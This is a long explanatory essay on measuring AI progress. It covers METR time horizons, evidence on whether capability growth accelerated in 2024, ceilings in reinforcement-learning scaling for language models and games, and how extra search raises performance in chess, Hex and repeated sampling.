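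The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's David Rein gives examples in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Guessing from file names which file holds a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes between a few minutes and half an hour, depending on experience. Repairing a neural network whose internal word representations have been scrambled takes about eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the average.

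It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve. In METR's original version, for tasks that take people t minutes,

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β·log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and each doubling of task length lowers it by β. Suppose each doubling halves the odds and the model has a two-hour horizon. It then succeeds on 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks, and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is half an hour. These rates are averages over tasks that vary a great deal. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

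Horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Rein gave for the years up to 2025.

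METR also tested work that calls for judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, but the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to one kind of work, and horizons for other kinds may be much shorter.

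### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Models that reason at length before answering began to appear in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether progress had accelerated, using four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

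Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once. The other five curved upwards at different rates, and the steepest, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date. A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. For ECI, it fitted them to the scores of models released up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated this. The main test was the average forecast error over the following six months. Epoch's main conclusions held for all four ways it selected the data, one of which was to use only record-setting models.

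Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: ECI, time horizons and mathematics. For these, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the upward curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate.

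WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch adds that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

Epoch also warns that the three accelerating measures cover mainly mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard to improve models in both subjects, which suit RL because a computer can check the answers. The study is good evidence that a large new investment in learning and longer reasoning raised performance where developers applied it, but much weaker evidence of a general acceleration. If most of the new benchmarks in an index test mathematics and coding, models trained for those subjects will climb faster than they would on a broader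 index.

Differences in timing between companies offer another clue to the cause. In a comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in ECI was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration might have come from adopting large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, rather than from AI assistance with research, to which METR attributes most of it. The explanations could both be partly right, and we can't separate them using Anthropic's public scores alone.

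### Why loss and the indices changed pace at different times

Ability does not seem to depend only on loss, because faster gains in ability have not coincided with faster falls in loss. ECI accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When the loss began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, neither ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching change.

On December 5, 2026, METR researchers proposed an explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures in OpenAI's models, in a note that they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual research. As Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports, they think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. One model might use another 10,000 tokens to find and correct a mistake, while another with the same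 loss might repeat the mistake. Both indices let models write at length, so better use of tokens can raise scores while loss stays the same. The researchers suggest that the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens as sources of improvement has changed over time in OpenAI's models.

This explanation accounts well for 2024 and fits Kaplan's observation, which Techkoll also reports, that large-scale RL greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss. It accounts less well for 2026. The indices could have stayed on trend while prediction improved much faster only if gains from using tokens slowed by about enough to compensate, which would be a coincidence. A simpler possibility is that a moderate acceleration may not be visible yet, because the faster fall in loss has lasted only about nine months and ECI scores are uncertain by several points. Researchers could test METR's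 explanation by limiting every model to the same short answers. If it is right, scores under that limit should follow the loss more closely.

### What a straight trend leaves open

Every benchmark eventually saturates: the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Rein, who helped create the science benchmark GPQA, said in 2025 that it was mostly saturated. Further gains can still matter a great deal. On a job with 100 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds 90 percent of the time. On a 200-question test with the same accuracy per question, the first model makes about two mistakes and the second usually makes none, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide.

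A high score can also overstate ability. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of software fixes that AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. The fixes passed the benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

An index avoids saturation by adding harder benchmarks, but the spacing of its scores depends on the formula. Another formula could fit the same answers and rank the models in the same order but stretch some gaps and shrink others, which would turn a straight trend into a curve. The index also cannot rise without new tests. If a model answers every question correctly, the results set no upper limit on its ability, so the estimate depends on the designers' assumptions.

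Time horizons have a natural unit, but equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their estimates of ability from item response theory, once rescaled, nearly matched the logarithm of METR's horizons. The same test results therefore show steady progress when plotted as ability and exponential progress in hours. Neither chart proves that the next doubling will be as easy as the last, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the existing pattern.

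The trend is fairly robust over the range that METR has measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, their times would understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time could change.

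Longer tasks will make these problems worse. METR had already warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks at the time, and Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human times for 29 percent of those tasks and used an expert's figure instead. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in less than ten months. Timing four people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 33,000 hours, or almost 17 years of full-time work. METR could use experts' estimates instead, but experts would have little to base them on, since few have watched anyone do the same month-long task several times.

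## Whether reinforcement learning reaches a ceiling

Reinforcement learning (RL) accounts for much of the recent gain in ability that pretraining loss doesn't explain. If gains from RL level off, developers lose that source of progress even if pretraining loss keeps falling. Most published scaling curves for RL on language models date from 2025 or later, and there are far fewer than for pretraining.

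### Learning from a reward

In pretraining, the model learns something from every passage, because the text supplies the correct next token however bad the model's guess was. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, express pretraining and RL as the same update with different weights on the tokens. Pretraining gives every token a weight of 1. In the simplest RL method, the model writes its own answers, and tokens get a weight of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model that never finds a correct answer therefore learns nothing.

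More common methods also use wrong answers. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, each scoring +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5, so each correct answer gets +1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all 16 are wrong, the average is −1 and every answer gets 0. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 16 times in 98 percent of groups, and it learns nothing from those groups.

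Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, calculated how much learning by trial and error slows a simple learner. If J is the probability of success, the push towards the right action is proportional to 1 − J when a teacher supplies the answer, and to J(1 − J) when the learner has to find it by trial and error. The second push is half as strong as the first at J = 0.5, a hundredth as strong at J = 0.01, and zero at J = 0.

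*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes one way around the problem, using programming tasks for which none of the model's sampled programs passed every test. Rewarding only complete success failed. Rewarding the share of tests passed got learning started, but it stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. Training succeeded when it began with this partial credit and then switched to rewarding only complete success. After a period with almost no successes, the model suddenly found the key strategy. The flat curve from the first method would have looked like a hard limit, although the same model could learn the tasks.

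### A run of 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor) to measure how RL scales. In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 similar problems held out of training and measured the average share of correct answers, which can't exceed 1. Using more compute meant training on the same problems more times.

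In their sigmoid, A is the ceiling, B sets the steepness, and C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. For the longest run, whose plateau they forecast from its first 50,000 GPU-hours, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, the model reaches 93 percent of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours, 98 percent after 100,000 and 99.95 percent after a million. Because most of the gain came in the first 50,000 GPU-hours, the forecast mainly tested whether the curve would flatten when the formula predicted.

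On a pretraining curve with the exponent of 0.05 that Ord used, ten times more compute removes 11 percent of the remaining gap. On this RL curve, once compute is far above C_mid, ten times more removes 98 percent of the remaining gap, so there is soon almost nothing left to gain from that model, recipe and set of problems.

Changing the recipe or the model moves the ceiling. The table gives the fitted values for several of the larger runs.

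| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |
| Mathematics and coding, tested on mathematics | 0.595 | 2.05 | 2,896 |
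| Mathematics and coding, tested on coding | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 |

Three runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the first and fifth rows hardly differ. The second and third rows show a real trade-off, because longer answers and larger batches slow early progress but raise the final score. According to the fitted curves, the standard recipe has made 79 percent of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, and the long-answer recipe only 18 percent. A developer who compared the two at that point would choose the one with the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues connect this to Sutton's essay, since the method that looks better with little compute can do worse with more. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's performance with only a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

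One measured ceiling depended on rounding errors. In this kind of training, one program generates the answers and another updates the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small numerical errors can push the model in the wrong direction. When the team computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, the fitted ceiling of their early recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Before the change, someone could easily have mistaken 0.52 for the limit of RL on these problems.

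The same change made little difference when they removed it from the finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, though it helped again on the larger one. Most of their other choices behaved similarly. Several raised the ceiling when added one at a time to a weak recipe, but mainly affected how fast the model approached it when removed one at a time from the final recipe. Researchers therefore can't yet sort design choices neatly into those that raise the ceiling and those that only save compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) attempts such a list, saying that the training problems, verifier quality and context length can move the ceiling, while numerical precision and the details of the loss mainly affect efficiency. But the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 shows that precision can also raise the ceiling.

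Each of these ceilings applies to one model, one collection of problems and one bounded score. The problems probably contribute to the plateau. A model learns nothing from problems that it always solves or never solves, and as training continues, fewer of the 52,000 problems lie between those extremes. The standard recipe drops problems that the model solves at least 90 percent of the time. Harder problems could restart progress, but nobody can calculate from A = 0.645 how much they would add.

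### Straight lines before the bend

Several studies in 2026 fitted the log-linear rule to RL instead. Cheng and colleagues cited Meta's report that the training scores of its Muse Spark model followed this rule. They also proved, for a simplified learner that picks a strategy and then carries it out, that the log-linear rule and the sigmoid both closely approximate a short stretch of training.

A steeper sigmoid stays nearly straight over a smaller range of compute. With a steepness of B = 1.92, going from 20 to 80 percent of the total gain takes only about 4 times as much compute. With B = 1.09, the value for coding in the table, it takes about 13 times as much. A log-linear fit over such a short range provides little evidence about what another tenfold increase in compute would do.

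Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study how pretraining affects the returns to RL, because this is very expensive to study on ordinary text. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if they got every move right. They used log-linear fits because most of their runs were too short to show a plateau.

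Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and this relationship became tighter as RL compute grew. At the highest level of RL compute, the ranking by loss matched the ranking by score almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. For the only model size with long enough runs to fit a sigmoid, the fitted ceiling also depended on pretraining loss. A smaller experiment on mathematics, using 14 versions of one language model pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, showed the same pattern.

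These results support Patel's argument that learning from experience should begin with a pretrained model, since RL gained little when it started from weakly pretrained models. But the best share of compute for RL rose with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for the 20-million-parameter model, which fits Sutton's expectation that experience will matter more over time. The models were small and the evidence comes mostly from one game, so the exact percentages may not apply to large language models.

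If the pattern holds at larger scale, the ceiling on RL depends partly on the pretrained model. Better pretraining could then raise that ceiling, and RL would keep improving from one generation of models to the next even if every individual run leveled off.

### Measuring progress in games

Games let researchers study RL without a pretrained model, but their scores are awkward to plot because a score can jump even if the agent's skill grows steadily. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent that aims and dodges well enough to score 5 or 10 points needs little more skill to score 15 or 20.

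*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaced the score with intrinsic performance, which is the least compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size. If an average score of 15 points takes at least 10^15 operations, every agent with that average has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, including one that used ten times as many operations. By definition, the best agents' intrinsic performance rises in proportion to compute, so the measure can't show whether RL keeps improving. It is useful for deciding how to divide compute between a larger model and more play. In most of the games studied, the best model for a given amount of compute was much smaller than it would be for predicting text or images.

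*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, used Elo ratings instead, like earlier work on board games such as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). The study's two games are single-player, so the team had every agent play the same 1,024 levels and compared their scores, counting the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner. Ignoring the margin of victory removes the distortion from an uneven scoring system.

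The ratings rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. At those rates, an agent would beat one trained on a tenth of the compute on roughly 80 percent of levels in StarPilot and 78 percent in Craftax, counting ties as half a win. The team fitted these trend lines to results from budgets between 10^15 and 10^17 operations, then trained agents with 10 and 100 times more compute.

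| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Measured Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The forecasts were good, and much better than forecasts of the ordinary game score, but both of the largest runs scored about 80 points below them. At 10^18 operations the team tried several model sizes, and the table shows the best. At 10^19 they had enough computation to try only the size that their formula recommended. A fairer comparison uses the recommended size at both scales. In that comparison, the last tenfold increase in computation added 210 points in StarPilot but only 123 in Craftax. The gains in Craftax may be starting to shrink, or the recommended settings may be less suitable at that scale. More runs at 10^19 would help show which.

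The largest Craftax agent scored a record 54.0 percent after 135 billion frames of play, while the best earlier published agent scored 20.6 percent after 4 billion. This is good evidence that a fairly simple learning method can turn much more experience into better play, but not that it learns more from each frame. Elo ratings measure only how players compare with each other, so a steady gain in rating doesn't translate into a steady improvement in play.

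### When one skill crowds out another

In Craftax, the best model size didn't grow steadily with compute. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, the smaller one won at 3 × 10^14, and the larger one was ahead again at 10^15. Someone who fitted a curve to only the first two budgets would have wrongly concluded that smaller models do better as compute grows.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching skills. On the first level of Craftax, an agent can earn rewards by fighting enemies or by finding its way into a dungeon, which gives more reward but is harder to reach. The agents first learned to fight. Around 3 × 10^14 operations, they learned to enter the dungeon and stopped fighting, because its door is always open. Replacing one skill with another did not require a larger network, and a small model can train on more frames with the same compute. The record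 of which achievements the agents unlocked fits this account, though the team presents it as a conjecture.

They connect it to what Schaul and colleagues had called ray interference, in which progress on one skill suppresses another. It needs two conditions. The skills must share parameters, so that an update that helps one can harm the other, and the learner must generate its own data, so that it gets little practice at what it does badly. In their smallest example, a learner has two tasks with success rates J1 and J2, and the first changes at the rate

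2·J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)·J2(1 − J2)

The first term is the task's gain from its own successes, and the second is its loss from updates for the other task. The second task follows the same formula with J1 and J2 exchanged. If the learner succeeds 50 percent of the time on the first task and 10 percent on the second, its performance improves at a rate of 0.10 on the first and declines at a rate of 0.006 on the second. If a teacher supplied the right answers, the same network would improve at both tasks.

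Once the learner has mastered the first task, its performance on the second can recover, but slowly. At a 5 percent success rate, it improves about 28 times more slowly than at 50 percent. Overall performance therefore stays flat for a long time before rising again. In simulations with eight tasks, the learners went through a series of these plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

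This makes an RL plateau hard to interpret. A run that has stopped improving may have reached its ceiling, or it may learn its next skill after ten times more training. Interference also depends on how the environment rewards different skills, which is why Zheng and colleagues argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. Their argument means that researchers can't assume a new environment has a scaling law and have to establish one each time. Forecasts for a particular game are still possible, since their own two laws worked well at larger budgets. They also tested only one learning algorithm, and another might suffer less from interference.

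### New abilities or better odds

A ceiling would be easier to explain if RL only made a model more reliable at things it could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing RL-trained models with the models they started from. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, coding and problems with pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.

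In another run, Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while Pass@256 steadily fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a model solves problem A on 30 percent of attempts and problem B on 1 percent, and RL changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but average Pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve problem B.

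The original models might have got some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set, the original model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the coding results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

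Interference between training problems helps to explain the losses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, 2025) found that learning to solve some problems made the model less likely to answer others correctly, and that RL favoured problems the model was already likely to solve. Focusing training on problems with low success rates notably improved Pass@N. The narrowing therefore results at least partly from how developers choose training problems.

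*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 simple mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved every one of them within 64 attempts, and a single random attempt was right 23.5 percent of the time. The study attributes most of the gain from short RL training to better answer formatting. Longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

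Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. The main reply came from ProRL, a project that trained for longer. According to Khatri and colleagues, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 RL steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model. It needed several measures to keep training stable, including resets and limits on how quickly the model's answers became uniform.

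The choice of tasks may matter as much as the length of training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks to control what the model had seen before. RL raised Pass@128 above the original model's only when pretraining had covered the task thinly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could do reliably. Standard mathematics and coding problems often fail the first condition because pretraining text is full of them, which would explain why Yue and colleagues saw no widening.

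*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies models trained on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. After RL, the models could solve puzzles with more numbers than any in training and use arrangements of operations they hadn't practised. They had learned to reuse small calculations as parts of larger ones, although some deeply nested, lopsided arrangements remained difficult.

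Cheng and colleagues found that after RL on mathematics, one model's Pass@1024 fell on much of the mathematics they tested, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but rose on BoxNet, a task at which the original model rarely succeeded. On BoxNet, Pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one coding benchmark.

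They also classified the strategy behind each answer, using 240 questions and 16 answers per question. RL reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the model's answers after RL used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model may already have been able to use these strategies, since 16 answers can easily miss a rare one. If it uses a strategy 2 percent of the time, 16 answers will miss it 72 percent of the time.

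The rise on BoxNet doesn't require new strategies either. If RL raises a problem's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, its Pass@1024 goes from about 10 to 64 percent, even though the model could already produce the solution before RL. By the same arithmetic, Pass@1024 falls when RL makes a rare but correct strategy rarer.

The effect of RL is easiest to see in chess, because Shen and colleagues could estimate the probability a model gave every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On some hard puzzles, it raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, while on others it strengthened a wrong move that the model had favoured from the start. Both changes became more common as the puzzles got harder, so their effects on Pass@16 largely cancelled out.

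Whether RL creates new abilities or only reweights existing ones depends partly on definition. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, and Yue and colleagues accept that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. In that sense RL only ever reweights, even when it takes a chess program from random moves to world-class play. A more useful measure is how many attempts the original model would need to find a correct answer. If it would need 64, RL has saved some computation, but if it would need a trillion, RL has added an ability that the model lacked for practical purposes.

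By that standard, the studies show small extensions on some tasks and losses on others. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training, so they can't establish a limit for the much larger runs at leading laboratories. Yue and colleagues also found that training a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one widened the range of problems it could solve. The small model was therefore capable of learning more, but the narrow range of answers it produced for itself had limited it.

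### Networks that stop learning

A network can become worse at learning the longer it trains, even when it has new problems and enough successes to learn from. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses skills it has already learned.

It seems to have several causes. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If training makes such a unit's input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and training no longer changes its weights, so it never recovers. Weights also tend to grow during training, so an update of the same size changes the network's behaviour less. RL is especially prone to the problem because its data change whenever the agent's behaviour does, so the network has to keep adapting.

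Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. They saw a similar decline in RL when a simulated ant had to keep relearning to walk as the friction of the ground changed.

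Their proposed cure is continual backprop, the algorithm that Sutton bases his confidence on when he says forgetting is curable. It regularly gives new random weights to a small share of the units that contribute least, so the network always has some fresh units to learn with. In their experiments, this kept the network learning throughout. Other researchers reset whole layers from time to time, keep the weights small, or rescale the signals between layers so that units are less likely to get stuck. Resetting whole layers works best when an agent has stored its experience and can quickly relearn from it. In a language model, resetting layers would erase much of what the model learned in pretraining.

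Sutton considers the cure essential. An agent meant to learn for its whole life can't keep improving with more computation if its network gradually loses its ability to learn. How much the problem affects the RL training of language models is less clear, because those runs last thousands of steps, while an agent in a simulator may make millions of updates.

To test whether an agent has stopped improving because its network can no longer learn from its experience, researchers can train a fresh network on the same experience. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) ran this test in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that had trained too heavily on its first experiences and then failed to improve. A new network learned well from the same data, so the data was good enough and the old network had lost the ability to use it.

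## Whether more search keeps raising performance

A network that has stopped learning can still give better answers with more computation per answer. Search uses the extra computation to compare candidate answers, without changing the network's parameters. How much this helps depends on how fast the number of candidates grows and how reliably the system can distinguish good ones from bad ones.

### Why each further move multiplies the work

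A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking two plies ahead (a ply is one turn by one player) means considering 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play, and six plies means about 1.8 billion. At Deep Blue's top speed of 200 million positions per second, a program that checked every line would need nine seconds for six plies, three hours for eight and 160 days for ten.

Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. Once a program has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject an alternative as soon as it finds one reply that wins a rook for the opponent, without examining the other replies. If it examines the best moves first, searching ten plies takes about half a second at Deep Blue's speed instead of 160 days. Even then, each further ply multiplies the work by about six on average.

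Modern chess engines also use pruning that can discard a good line by mistake. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches promising lines beyond its stated depth and cuts others short. But it stops using each pruning technique beyond a certain depth, so with infinite time it would still find the best play.

Programs modelled on AlphaZero search more selectively. A neural network suggests likely moves and estimates who is winning, and the search mostly examines moves that look promising or that it has hardly tried. If the network highly rates a move that wins a pawn, the search may find a dangerous reply and switch to a safer move.

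### How much strength the extra work buys

In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess program Belle play each other at different search depths. An extra ply was worth roughly 200 Elo points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. Later estimates are for doubling an engine's speed instead. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, an essay from about 2015, experts had once thought that doubling added 50 points, but by then the estimate was closer to 30.

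Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the effect over a much wider range. He trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on hardware that cost about $43 to rent, then varied only how much it searched before each move. It played against Stockfish 13 set to several fixed strengths. The table shows which of these strengths was the closest match for each amount of search.

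| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Draws in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | 24 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 56 |

Search added almost 1,600 points to an unchanged network, but the gain from each tenfold increase shrank. It fell from 469 points to 189, a drop far larger than the margin of error of about 50 points on each rating. The further drop to 137 could be chance. Part of the decline may also come from how the program used its hardware. It explored one line at a time up to 1,000 searches, but at the two highest settings it explored 4 and then 16 at once, so it had to choose some lines before seeing the results of others.

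### Perfect play and the effect of draws

No amount of search can improve on perfect play. Most experts expect a perfectly played game of chess to end in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, ratings bunch together near the top, because a strong player can draw against an even stronger one.

A program that wins 10 percent of its games against a rival and draws the rest scores 55 percent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. A program that draws 98 percent of its games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest is only 7 points behind. Reaching perfect play from there might take an enormous amount of search but would barely raise the program's rating.

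The rising number of draws in Braun's matches is consistent with this explanation. Elo gains may therefore be shrinking because better moves now change fewer results, even if deeper search still finds them. Testers can partly separate this effect from a failure to find better moves by starting games from positions that favour one side, where the defender has to work harder for a draw.

### Trading training for search in Hex

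In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones measured how close game-playing agents came to perfect play in Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombus-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. A program called MoHex plays the game perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero.

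On every board, the best agents began at the level of random play, gained about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and then levelled off at zero Elo. In the range where Elo was rising, an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games.

Jones points out that a simple lottery gives the same result. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, a player with twice the compute wins two times in three. With ten times the compute, it would win ten games in eleven, a lead of 400 points, not far below the 500 measured. But a Hex agent can't keep improving forever as a lottery player can, because it eventually has no mistakes left to remove.

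The compute needed for perfect play in Hex rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column. Over the six steps from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, that comes to a factor of about 118,000. If the trend continued, perfect play on an 11 × 11 board would take 49 times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar steady gains in strength with training compute for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

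Jones then varied the number of positions the trained agents searched while playing, from 1 to 512. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search at the same strength. He had thought compute during play was much cheaper than compute during training, so he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He came to believe this was possible because search during play has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The choice between them depends on how often people will use the system, because its developer pays for training once and for search at every move.

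AlphaZero's training also consists largely of search. The program searches before each move of its practice games, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will select. Jones's exchange rate therefore compares searching in advance and storing the results in the network with searching during play.

More search does not always make up for a weaker network. Braun trained a smaller network to imitate a larger one, and it trailed the larger network by 176 Elo points when both used 25 searches per move. With 250 searches each, the gap grew to 258 points.

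### Many answers from one language model

The simplest way for a language model to search is to write many separate answers to the same problem. If each answer has an independent chance p of being right,

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.1, 22 answers include a right one 90 percent of the time, and 44 do so 99 percent of the time.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested whether performance keeps rising as a model generates more answers per problem, up to 10,000. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a model with 160 million parameters was right 0.27 percent of the time with one attempt, but at least one of its 10,000 attempts was right for 57 percent of the problems. On a set of real software repairs, which the project's own tests can check, another model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved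 43 percent with one attempt.

Sampling can't help when the model has practically no chance of success. That 160-million-parameter model and seven others from the same family solved none of the problems in a programming competition set, even with 10,000 attempts each.

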